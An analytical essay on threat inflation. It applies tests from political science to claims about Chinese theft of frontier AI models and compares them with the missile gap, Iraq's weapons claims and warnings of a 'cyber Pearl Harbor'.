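# Cyber threat inflation and claims about the theft of frontier AI

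## What threat inflation is and how to recognise it

Threat inflation is a term from political science for raising concern about a danger beyond what the evidence supports. Much of the scholarship on it grew out of the American debate over invading Iraq in 2003, and writers on computer security later applied the idea to warnings about hacking. It is now relevant to claims by American officials, members of Congress and AI companies that China steals, or will soon steal, the most capable AI systems built in the United States. Some of these claims may be exaggerated, while others may be true or even too mild, and people outside the government and the companies have to decide how much to believe.

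Claims about the theft of frontier AI are hard for the public to check, because most of the evidence is secret or comes from someone with a stake in the matter. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models, in which the chairmen wrote that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". The committees drew on public research, company documents, an advisory from three federal agencies, classified briefings, and talks with American AI developers, who compete with the Chinese firms. They put some of their material in a classified annex, so the public can check only part of the evidence.

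The government itself depends on the companies for much of what it knows. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Those figures came from Anthropic's own records. In April the Office of Senator Banks (2026) released letters asking nine AI companies how they detect Chinese espionage and whether they would tell the government about it. That autumn Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee, asked five companies for data on every known attempt to reach their models illegally, according to Alper's Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

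### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A thief would most want such a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has a working copy of the model. Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training and running models more effectively. They are hard to guard because an engineer can memorise them. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anybody with access to the company's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

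Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires no access to weights, and people disagree about whether to call it theft. The "stolen intelligence" in the House chairmen's foreword refers to outputs that Chinese developers harvested from American models, but a reader could easily take it to mean copied weights.

A cyberattack is a digital operation meant to disrupt, damage or coerce, such as one that shuts down a power station. Cyber espionage means secretly entering computer systems to copy information, and the spy usually wants those systems to keep working normally. Journalists and politicians often call both "attacks". Stealing a model's weights over a network would be espionage.

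Attribution means identifying who carried out a digital operation, with a stated degree of confidence. Investigators seldom have a confession, so they reason from traces. The Insider's *Китайские хакеры, связанные с властями КНР, выдавали себя за бывшую сотрудницу* describes a campaign in which hackers posed as American AI specialists, including a former White House official, and tried to steal the email passwords of about ten experts on AI policy. The security company Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malicious software, its network infrastructure and a choice of targets that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. None of these clues is conclusive, but together they leave less doubt than any one alone. Proofpoint also made a separate inference about motive. It thought the targets pointed to an interest in American policy and not only in stealing technology.

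### A definition and four tests

The usual definition of threat inflation comes from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall. In the opening chapter of their edited volume, *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (2009), they describe it as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Scope and urgency are separate, so a warning can be right about how bad a theft would be and wrong about how soon it is likely. Thrall and Cramer admit that many scholars, including several contributors to the book, find the definition imperfect, but they keep it as a baseline for comparing rival explanations.

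Kaufmann's *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), a study of the case for the Iraq war, gives four signs that distinguish threat inflation from "ordinary conservatism" in judging threats. Kaufmann joined them with "or", so any one is enough, though he thought the Bush administration's claims about Iraq showed all four. The examples that follow are invented.

One sign of threat inflation is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. Suppose a senator announces that a foreign intelligence service has already copied the weights of every American frontier model. Independent security researchers might disagree about whether the service has copied one model or none. But if none of them would defend the claim that it has copied every model, that claim is outside the range of honest disagreement.

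Kaufmann's next sign is a run of worst-case claims about questions that have little to do with one another. Suppose an agency publishes five judgements about a rival state, covering the skill of its hackers, the size of its chip stocks, the loyalty of its companies, the stability of its leadership and the quality of its universities, and all five fall in the more alarming half of the expert range. An unbiased analyst should land in that half about half the time, so if the questions are unrelated, all five would land there by chance about once in 32 tries. The more the questions are linked, the weaker the evidence of bias, and some of these may be linked, since good universities may well produce good hackers.

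Another sign is a double standard for evidence, which means accepting alarming evidence with almost no scrutiny while expecting near-certainty from reassuring evidence. For example, a committee might treat a single anonymous tip about a theft as grounds for action, but set aside a forensic report that found no intrusion, on the grounds that the investigators could not rule one out completely. Either standard might be defensible if the committee applied it to both documents.

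The last sign is circular reasoning. An analyst argues that a Chinese company must have stolen an American model, because its own model improved so fast. A colleague asks why the company's engineers could not have made the improvement themselves, and the analyst answers that the company is known to steal. If that reputation rests on earlier inferences of the same sort, the argument includes no evidence of a theft. Kaufmann found the same reasoning in the Iraq debate, where officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

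### Lies, errors and caution

None of the four signs requires anyone to have lied, because threat inflation can consist entirely of true statements. In a Cato Institute chapter, Benjamin Friedman gives the example of warning someone on the beginners' slopes of New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are accurate, but the speaker leaves out that an avalanche in New Hampshire is very unlikely. Friedman thinks American leaders often do the same with security threats, naming a dangerous possibility without saying how probable it is.

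Statements about AI theft easily take this form because the possibility is so striking. Khanna wrote in his letters that China's theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click. That may be correct, but it doesn't indicate how likely such a theft is. Khanna was asking the companies for the kind of data that could be used to estimate this. When the word "could" appears in such a warning, it helps to look nearby for a number, or at least a word like "unlikely".

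Scholars disagree about whether sincere exaggeration counts as threat inflation. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, keeps the term for people who knowingly exaggerate. She calls it "threat emphasis" when a politician sincerely believes the danger is massive and appeals to fear to get something done, and she puts misperception in a separate category. But she concedes that knowing exaggeration and sincere emphasis are hard to tell apart without knowing what the speaker intended. Thrall and Cramer leave the motive open, and their survey of the field describes several ways honest people come to overstate a threat. One is the fundamental attribution error, in which people explain a rival's behaviour by its character and their own by circumstances, so the rival's weapons look aggressive and their own look defensive. More recently, *The Damocles Delusion* argues that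 a sense of power inflates the perception of threats, which would mean that strong states are especially prone to sincere alarm.

Friedman suspects that analysts blame misperception too often, partly because the diagnosis flatters them as the people who can correct it, and partly because it leads to harmless remedies such as better intelligence. In his theory, nations misjudge threats mainly because leaders deliberately mislead the public.

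Thrall and Cramer's broader definition is easier for outsiders to apply than Rosenberg's. Outsiders can sometimes compare a claim with the evidence behind it, but they can hardly ever tell what the person who made it was thinking, as Rosenberg's definition requires.

An estimate is wrong if it doesn't match the facts, and inflated if it claims more than the evidence available at the time supports. An analyst who weighs good evidence carefully and still reaches the wrong conclusion has made an honest error but hasn't inflated the threat. Someone who announces, on the strength of a rumour, that a company's model weights have been stolen has inflated the threat, even if an investigation later confirms the theft.

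Threat inflation is harder to distinguish from ordinary caution. Evidence about foreign spies nearly always allows a range of readings, and favouring the more worrying ones is a normal part of a security official's job. It is also normal for an engineer to design a data centre to withstand a very capable attacker without claiming that one is coming. Caution becomes inflation when the official presents the most worrying reading as the only one, or makes a claim more alarming than the evidence allows. Friedman admits that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

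### The trouble with "disinterested"

To call a threat inflated, someone has to judge what a disinterested analysis would justify, and on national security there may be nobody suitable to do so. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, an early attempt to apply the concept to hacking, Brito and Watkins (2011) list the people who have their own motives for inflating threats: members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists, policy experts, academics, and civilian, military and intelligence officials. That includes nearly everyone who might serve as a judge. Critics of inflation have commitments too. Brito and Watkins were arguing against federal regulation of private networks, and Friedman's chapter is part of a broader argument for a more restrained American foreign policy.

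Thrall and Cramer set out a related objection from realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and insecurity. In the realist view, leaders never have enough intelligence and cannot read other states' intentions, so they plan for bad cases. What looks like inflation is then mostly disagreement about how likely or serious the worst case is. In hindsight, an estimate that turned out wrong looks dishonest even if it was reasonable when it was made. On this account, it is usually impossible to know at the time where the range of plausible readings ends, a point Thrall and Cramer credit to the political scientist Ronald Krebs. In *Correspondence* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann offered competing explanations of how public debate had worked before the Iraq war.

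Kaufmann has a fair answer to the concern about hindsight, because his signs of threat inflation depend on what people could have known at the time. He maintains that the information needed to refute nearly all the administration's claims about Iraq existed before the war, both inside and outside the government. Where such a record survives, a historian can apply the tests without relying on hindsight. For claims about AI theft, outsiders often have no such record. If the evidence is in a classified annex or a company's logs, they can't tell whether a claim goes beyond it.

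The four tests differ in how much they depend on a disinterested source. A reader can find circular reasoning in the argument itself, without secret evidence or a neutral expert. Double standards are nearly as easy to see when a speaker shows how he treated the evidence on both sides, but impossible to see when he publishes only the alarming evidence. The test that looks for a run of worst cases has the same problem, since an agency whose job is to warn may publish its worrying judgements and withhold the reassuring ones.

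The plausibility test is the hardest to apply, because few experts know how well the AI companies guard their models, and most of those who know work for the companies, the government or firms that sell security. A partial solution is to look for people with opposed interests rather than a neutral person. Friedman describes an optimistic theory of democracy in which the air force corrects the army's exaggerations because it wants the same money, but he doubts that this works reliably. Still, a claim that survives scrutiny from people who would gain by refuting it deserves more belief than one examined only by those who benefit from it.

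These tests can show that a warning is badly argued, but they cannot measure the danger, and the warning may still be right. They also leave many claims undecided, a limit that Brito and Watkins pass over too quickly. Brito and Watkins observe that there was very little verifiable evidence for the cyber threats of their day, and conclude that the official story had inflated the threat. The lack of verifiable evidence justifies withholding belief, but it does not show that officials with access to classified material went beyond what they had read. For many claims about AI theft, an outsider can conclude only that they are unverified, which is different from finding them inflated.

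### Threat underestimation

The opposite error is threat underestimation, giving a danger less weight than the evidence justifies. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the United States persistently exaggerated the danger from international communism during the Cold War. He also notes that many people underestimated Hitler in the 1930s, and he traces part of that failure to an earlier exaggeration. They had assumed that the next war would annihilate humanity, so they concluded that Hitler could not be willing to risk one. Mueller quotes Robert Jervis, a scholar of misperception, as saying that those who remember the past "are condemned to making the opposite mistakes".

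Rosenberg points out that politicians usually have more to fear from underestimating a threat than from overstating it. One exception came in a 2012 presidential debate, when Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States. The claim hurt Romney politically, though largely because he seemed to be playing down the danger from terrorism.

AI companies face a different mix of pressures. They may benefit from accusing a foreign rival, but not from admitting that their own defences are weak, and stronger security can slow their research. According to people who spoke to NDTV, some OpenAI staff concluded after raising security concerns that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. The sources are unnamed and OpenAI disputes their account, so it is weak evidence of how secure the company is. It is still a reason not to assume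 that everyone with inside knowledge overstates the threat.

Kaufmann's signs also apply to understating a threat, with the best case in place of the worst. A sceptic also applies a double standard, for example, if he demands courtroom proof that Chinese hackers were behind an intrusion but takes a company's word that its weights are safe.

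## The missile gap and Iraq's weapons

Outsiders can rarely check a claim about AI theft against the secret evidence behind it, but much of the evidence behind some older claims is now public. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and in 2002 and 2003 most believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Both beliefs were false. Nobody in the West had the evidence to settle the missile question in 1960, but by the time of the Iraq war inspectors had gathered most of the evidence needed to refute the claim about nuclear weapons, though not the one about chemical and biological weapons.

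### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a type of missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That October it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. In December the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. A 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) calls this the greatest of the overestimates. Over the next two years the agencies pushed the dates back somewhat but still expected a large and steady build-up.

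In late 1959 the US intelligence agencies drafted the estimate that began their open quarrel over the size of the Soviet missile force, and they approved it in February 1960. It counted launchers, which show how many missiles a country can fire at once. The table compares it with the September 1961 National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The last column gives the true numbers according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal history by the CIA analysts Parkinson and Potter.

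| Soviet ICBM launchers | Agencies, February 1960 | Air Force dissent, 1960 | Agencies, September 1961 | Air Force dissent, 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The Air Force's figure for that date was within the range the other agencies accepted, though people often blame the Air Force for the missile gap. Its dissent made a difference only for later years.

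The agencies knew a good deal about how the Soviet missile performed because they could monitor test flights, but they knew almost nothing about how many the Soviets were building or where they were deploying them. They therefore estimated the numbers from what Soviet industry could produce, basing the low end of the 1960 projection on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal" in a note of February 1961. He wrote that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had to, because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer.

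Some of the evidence counted against a missile gap. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a large deployment would need as many as half a million construction workers, and they found no sign of such an effort. In early 1960 specialists from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. According to Parkinson and Potter, they could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam.

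The estimators replied that American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, so a failure to find missiles did not prove there were none. That was true, but it meant their estimate still depended on their assumptions. The most important assumption was that the Soviets would widely deploy the missile they kept testing. But the Soviets had decided, probably in 1958, to build very few. The missile was huge and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long, and a smaller replacement was on the way.

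The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and in a paper that June the CIA accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

The public debate was cruder than the one inside the intelligence agencies. Air Force generals warned that the Soviets could destroy America's ability to retaliate, and influential senators, including Lyndon Johnson and John Kennedy, supported them. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. An analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, recalls in the NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that newspapers were crediting the Soviets with hundreds of working launchers. But in August 1960 most of the agencies agreed that the Soviets had only "a few—say 10" ICBMs in place.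 The newspapers had reported projections for later years as the current count.

Satellites did most to settle the question. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960 and brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. By the following summer, analysts could recognise launch sites under construction and see that many of the places the Air Force suspected had none. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and British, had also told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50. One of its four reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This resembles the later circular reasoning about Iraq's intentions and weapons.

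### Were the estimates reasonable?

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous" in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a booklet the CIA published for the fiftieth anniversary. The agency uses the same phrase on its web page *What was the Missile Gap?* The description has some merit, because the estimators told one another how little they knew, recorded dissents on both the high and the low side, and changed their minds within months of getting good pictures.

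But Bird and Bird also list biased analysis among the causes of the gap, and they observe that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them. In August 1960 the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, projected 200 Soviet ICBMs for mid-1963, while the CIA projected 400 and the Air Force 700. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth, but a low estimate also helped their case for funding, so it's hard to say how much of their accuracy came from good analysis.

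The British are a better comparison because they had less at stake in that quarrel. Their analysts worked from very similar raw intelligence, perhaps the same, and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately. The Americans could therefore have drawn a different conclusion from their evidence. The two countries' analysts started from different assumptions about what the Soviets were trying to do. However, for most of the period the British did rather badly on the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. Their method was not better in general, and someone who decided around 1960 to trust British estimates over American ones would have been better informed about ICBMs but worse informed about shorter-range missiles.

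The 1960 estimate of 140 to 200 launchers was too high, but its narrow range is harder to defend. The range implied that the agencies could have told 100 launchers from 200, when they couldn't have told 4 from 200. A range that reflected the evidence would have run from almost none to several hundred. Judged by whether they claimed more than the evidence supported, the estimators were overconfident, and the people who told the public that the Soviets already had hundreds of missiles were inflating the threat.

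### The case against Iraq

The Bush administration began its public campaign for war with Iraq in the summer of 2002 and invaded in March 2003. Kaufmann, whose four tests of inflation come from this case, examined the administration's claims one by one. His 2004 account of who knew what inside the government predates the reports of the main official inquiries.

From September 2002, officials said that Iraq was trying to import aluminium tubes fit only for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Outside experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, gave several reasons to doubt this. Iraq's centrifuge programme had abandoned the tubes' alloy before 1991. Their coating suited rockets but not centrifuges. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far more than it would need for enrichment. The tubes also matched the casings of a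 munition that Iraq's army had used for fifteen years.

Kaufmann goes further and says that analysts at the CIA and the Departments of Energy and State had already rejected the centrifuge theory. This is doubtful for the CIA, because his own notes list the October 2002 estimate issued by the agency's director among the places where the theory appeared. The State Department's intelligence bureau did dissent from that estimate. But if the CIA largely believed the theory, his statement that the errors did not come from the intelligence agencies is too strong.

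In January 2003 President Bush, citing British intelligence, said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. The claim concerned Niger and rested on documents that the IAEA found to be fakes. One bore the supposed signature of a minister who had been out of power for eleven years. According to Kaufmann, the CIA had told the White House almost a year earlier that the claim was not credible, and a White House official then got the agency to agree that the British had at least reported it. Uranium ore would have been useless to Iraq, which had no working means of enriching it.

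Officials also used history to discredit cautious experts. Bush said that inspectors had found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was six months from a bomb, and his defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, argued that experts who had been so wrong then could be wrong again. But the inspectors had concluded that Iraq was at least eighteen months, and probably four to five years, from having enough enriched uranium for one weapon.

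The administration's strongest evidence concerned chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had owned such weapons before 1991 and had obstructed inspectors for years afterwards. Workshops for making them are also small and easy to hide. Many experts thought before the war that Iraq probably had active programmes, but officials claimed certainty, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency reported at the time that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing or storing chemical weapons. American search teams later found no stockpiles.

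The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which posed very different dangers. Iraq plausibly had chemical or biological weapons, but dozens of countries had them or could soon make them. A nuclear bomb would have been far worse, but the evidence for one was poor. Someone who hears that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction can easily imagine a threat as likely as chemical or biological weapons and as terrible as a nuclear bomb. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said afterwards that officials had settled on these weapons as the one issue "that everyone could agree on".

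In one poll, 69 per cent of Americans believed that Iraq already had nuclear weapons, although the administration's main claim was that it might get them fairly soon. The polls can't show that the label caused the confusion, but it probably added to it. "Stolen intelligence" could mislead in the same way if readers see evidence that a model's outputs were harvested and assume the harm that would come from copying its weights.

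### Why public debate did not correct the claims

Many political scientists expected a democracy's "marketplace of ideas" to expose weak reasons for war through open debate, because the voters who would bear the burden of a war have a motive to examine the case for it. Kaufmann gives five causes for the failure of that marketplace over Iraq.

Before 2002, the debate over Iraq was about whether the United States could stop Saddam Hussein from attacking his neighbours. Most experts thought it could, so advocates of war would probably have lost that debate. The administration shifted the debate to whether he might attack Americans directly or arm terrorists who would, and many supporters of containment changed sides. Kaufmann compares this to the 1850s, when the Republicans made slavery the main issue in national politics and split the Democrats, who had usually beaten them on economic policy.

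The administration's control of intelligence was another cause. Shortly before Congress voted on the war in October 2002, the administration published part of the intelligence estimate on Iraq but withheld forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's dissent about the tubes. It did not release the dissents until July 2003.

The White House also had more authority than its critics. Kaufmann cites a Gallup survey from December 2002 in which 52 per cent of respondents trusted the administration more and 36 per cent trusted the foreign inspectors more.

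Congress and television news should have challenged the case for war more strongly. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings that summer and autumn, and none of them questioned the nuclear claims. In two weeks of television news just before the war, only 4 per cent of the 393 people quoted were Americans expressing doubt.

The fifth cause was the shock of the September 11, 2001, attacks, though Kaufmann isn't sure that the war depended on it. The other four causes are built into American politics, so he thinks the same thing could happen again.

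His polls leave some doubt about how much the campaign achieved. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003. But it had been 74 per cent in November 2001, well before the campaign began, so officials were partly winning back earlier supporters.

In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann disagreed about what had gone wrong. According to Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), Krebs thought the opposition could not have won once the administration had decided on war. The blog connects this to his idea of "rhetorical coercion", in which a speaker leaves opponents with no reply they can safely make in public, so they fall silent without changing their minds. If so, publishing the forty dissents might have made little difference, because the critics weren't quiet out of ignorance.

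*Militarized Patriotism* (2007) also disputes Kaufmann's account. It argues that neither executive power nor fear after September 11 explains the failure, and that the opposition was already silent in early 2002. If that timing is right, a campaign that began in the summer can't have caused the silence. Kaufmann concedes part of the point when he says that politicians were "either persuaded or intimidated", but his five causes explain persuasion better than intimidation.

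### Error, persuasion and interest

Misperception explains much of the missile gap. The Soviet Union was secretive, had recently launched Sputnik, and had a leader who boasted about weapons he didn't have. American estimators assumed he would build what they would have built in his place. Misperception explains less about Iraq. An honest mistake might account for believing that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges, but not for leaving the dissents out of the published estimate.

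Deliberate persuasion fits the Iraq case better, especially the handling of the uranium claim. Officials may well still have believed Iraq had the weapons and chosen the evidence that would convince others, as one of them suggested when he told a reporter it was "just a matter of emphasis". Whatever officials believe, outsiders can ask whether a government has published any of the evidence against its own claim.

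The third explanation concerns who gains. In his Cato Institute chapter, Benjamin Friedman argues that small groups with a lot at stake usually beat a large public in which each person has only a little at stake. If a response to a danger would greatly benefit a few organisations and spread the cost over all taxpayers, those organisations have good reason to publicise the danger, and hardly anyone has reason to spend time checking their claims. Checking is also expensive, and few people outside the government can afford to monitor foreign missiles.

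The Air Force's footnotes fit this theory well. So do the Iraqi exiles who, according to Kaufmann, supplied the stories about the tubes and some supposed mobile weapons laboratories. The American government was paying them for information, and they stood to gain from Saddam's fall. But self-interest doesn't explain why the CIA, which wasn't buying missiles, was nearly as wrong as the Air Force about 1961.

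Friedman's theory also predicts that the government will do little about a threat when the response would put heavy costs on a few and spread the benefits thinly. Strict security rules for AI companies would fit this pattern, because a handful of firms would pay for them and the whole country would share the protection. If the theory is right, the government might adopt such rules too slowly even if the danger of theft were serious.

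### Judging a claim before the facts are known

Nobody outside the Soviet government could have known in early 1960 that the Soviets had only about four ICBM launchers. A careful reader of the secret papers could have seen that the agencies had not confirmed any site beyond the test range, and that their figures came from assumptions about factories. That was enough reason to distrust a precise number, but not to conclude that the Soviets had no missiles. The September 1961 estimate that lowered the ICBM count also confirmed that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. Someone who had dismissed the whole Soviet missile threat as Air Force propaganda would have been badly wrong.

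The facts about Iraq's supposed nuclear programme were largely available before the war. Enriching uranium takes big, fixed installations, and between December 2002 and March 2003 inspectors visited more than 140 sites and found no sign of a revived programme. Anyone who looked at their reports had good reason to reject the nuclear claim. For chemical and biological weapons, the best judgement before the war was probably that Iraq had some, but this was false. A person could reason well about these weapons and still be wrong, so their absence doesn't by itself show that everyone who expected to find them had inflated the threat.

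The missile gap and Iraq don't show how often official warnings are exaggerated, because scholars study them for how completely the claims failed. Warnings that proved correct attract fewer books about how people came to believe them. Both cases also concern objects that someone could eventually photograph or visit, such as launch pads, whereas a satellite can't show whether a spy has copied a file.

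## Predictions of a "cyber Pearl Harbor"

American officials have often compared the danger of cyberattacks to the Japanese surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is the best-known cyber-doom scenario, meaning a prediction that a digital attack will cause mass death, social collapse or national defeat. People have been predicting one since 1991, and none has happened. Much of their evidence was poor, but it is harder to say how much danger there was.

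### From 1991 to Panetta's speech

Winn Schwartau, a computer security writer, used the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" in testimony to Congress in 1991. Senior officials took it up a few years later, and Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* quotes several of them. In June 1996 CIA director John Deutch warned that hackers could launch such an attack on vital American information systems. A month later Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick told a Senate subcommittee that "we will have a cyber-equivalent of Pearl Harbor at some point". She wanted the government to act before it happened. Sam Nunn, who had recently left the Senate, made the same request in March 1998, saying nobody should wait for a perfect solution.

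At a U.S. Senate hearing that year, members of the hacker group L0pht testified that a few skilled people with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. Neumann, a computer security expert, agreed and thought it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make people pay attention, according to the hearing record, *S. Hrg. 105-614*. George Smith disagreed in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he pointed out that none of the frightening scenarios had happened yet.

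Leon Panetta did more than anyone else to make the comparison famous. At his confirmation hearing for defense secretary, he said that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyberattack that crippled the electrical grid and the financial system (quoted in Trautman 2016, *Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*). He developed the idea in an October 2012 speech to business leaders in New York, *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*.

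Panetta began with the Shamoon virus, which two months earlier had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. He then said that intruders had got into some of the control systems that run American plants and transport, but he gave no details that anyone could check. He went on to describe what attackers could do, such as derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating a city's water or cutting off power across large parts of the country. His "cyber Pearl Harbor" was the combined result of several such attacks, in the worst case alongside a physical attack on the United States, which is closer to an ordinary war than the phrase suggests.

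Panetta asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. He wanted companies to be able to share threat information without risking lawsuits, and he wanted basic security standards for power plants, water treatment and gas pipelines. He gave no date for the attack, though he called the present "a pre-9/11 moment" and said the attackers were plotting. An op-ed on the Brookings Institution's website, *Pentagon Chief Reveals 'Classified' Cyber Threats … That You Read in August*, criticized the newly declassified parts of the speech as old news, though this also meant that outsiders could check them.

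### Brito and Watkins's case

*Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, which Brito and Watkins had published the year before, concentrated on two influential warnings. One came from a commission that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had set up to advise the next president. In December 2008 its members reported that America was losing a battle in cyberspace and recommended that the federal government regulate cyberspace. The other was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and Robert Knake. They wrote "These are not hypotheticals" in describing an attack that would set refineries on fire, release clouds of chlorine, derail trains and kill several thousand Americans, all within fifteen minutes.

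The little public evidence that Brito and Watkins could find concerned much less serious operations. The commission listed cases of espionage. Clarke and Knake relied mainly on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops working. Attackers had used them against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. But someone who can steal documents or block a website can't necessarily derail a train.

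Those giving the warnings often pointed to secret evidence. The commission had received classified briefings, and Clarke and Knake said that security agencies seemed to have found "logic bombs", hidden programs that an enemy could trigger later, throughout the electrical grid. They also suggested that states were saving their best weapons for a real war. By that reasoning, even weak attacks are evidence that states can launch powerful ones. Brito and Watkins compared the warnings to the arguments about Iraq.

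The suggestion that somebody was hiding a sophisticated weapon was reasonable. In June 2010, within months of the book's publication, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges and that many people attribute to a state. Brito and Watkins accept Stuxnet as a verified threat because anyone can examine its code. They add that a single case shows such weapons are possible but not how likely anyone is to use them against a power grid.

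In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page, citing unnamed intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian hackers had penetrated the grid. A congresswoman quoted the article at a hearing that July, and a *New York Times* reviewer later cited it in support of *Cyber War*. Because both took the claim from the article, a reader who saw it in all three places might have mistaken one report for three separate confirmations.

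Finally, some of the people giving warnings stood to gain. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, was a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton when he told CBS that foreign hackers could cause a blackout. Brito and Watkins feared the growth of a "cyber-industrial complex" like the Cold War arms industry. That industry had spread work on one bomber, the B-70, so widely that 70 of the 96 senators had a major part of it in their states. Such an interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make it false.

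### Probes and a power cut in Brazil

The commission supported its warning partly with the fact that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A probe checks whether a computer will respond or has a known weakness, without breaking in or doing damage. Brito and Watkins compare it to trying a doorknob, which even an amateur can do. Spammers and criminals run programs that constantly probe every website.

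The totals also varied enormously. In April 2009, a few months after the commission reported, a Defense Department official quoted in a news story put the figure at 360 million probes a day, roughly a thousand times higher. A year later a congressman said that federal networks faced more than a million. Hostile activity can hardly have risen and fallen that fast, so they were probably counting different things. In such a total, a spammer's automatic scan would also count as much as a spy's first step into a weapons laboratory. Panetta was still using the statistic in 2012, when he said that people probed the department's networks millions of times a day.

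Clarke and Knake blamed criminal hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* made a similar claim, citing unnamed intelligence sources. The power company, the national grid operator and the energy regulator each investigated and concluded that soot and dust on transmission line insulators had caused the failure. Brazil had another blackout days after the broadcast, and a leaked State Department cable shows that American diplomats also ruled out hackers as the cause of that one.

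Clarke and Knake cited Tom Donahue, a senior CIA official who had said publicly that a cyberattack had caused power cuts overseas. Brito and Watkins seem to think that the Brazilian findings refute his statement. The findings do refute it if he meant Brazil, but if he meant another country, outsiders can't tell whether he was right.

### The reply from Princeton

Jeremy Epstein responded to an earlier version of the paper in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog. He agrees that Clarke's book contains technical errors, that hackers did not cause the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, though Clarke had suggested they might have, and that contractors had rushed into cybersecurity for the money. But he thinks that the threat is real and growing and that Brito and Watkins were wrong to call it exaggerated.

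Epstein compares network probes to someone rattling your doorknob thousands of times a day, which would mean you live in a bad neighbourhood. That is true of everyone on the internet. The probes are a good reason to secure a network, but they aren't evidence that the people behind them can black out a city.

He also accuses Brito and Watkins of claiming that denial-of-service attacks were the only verified ones, when attacks on water systems had also been verified. In the published article, they claim only that Clarke and Knake offered no other verifiable evidence. His example is still a good reason not to judge the whole danger by one badly argued book.

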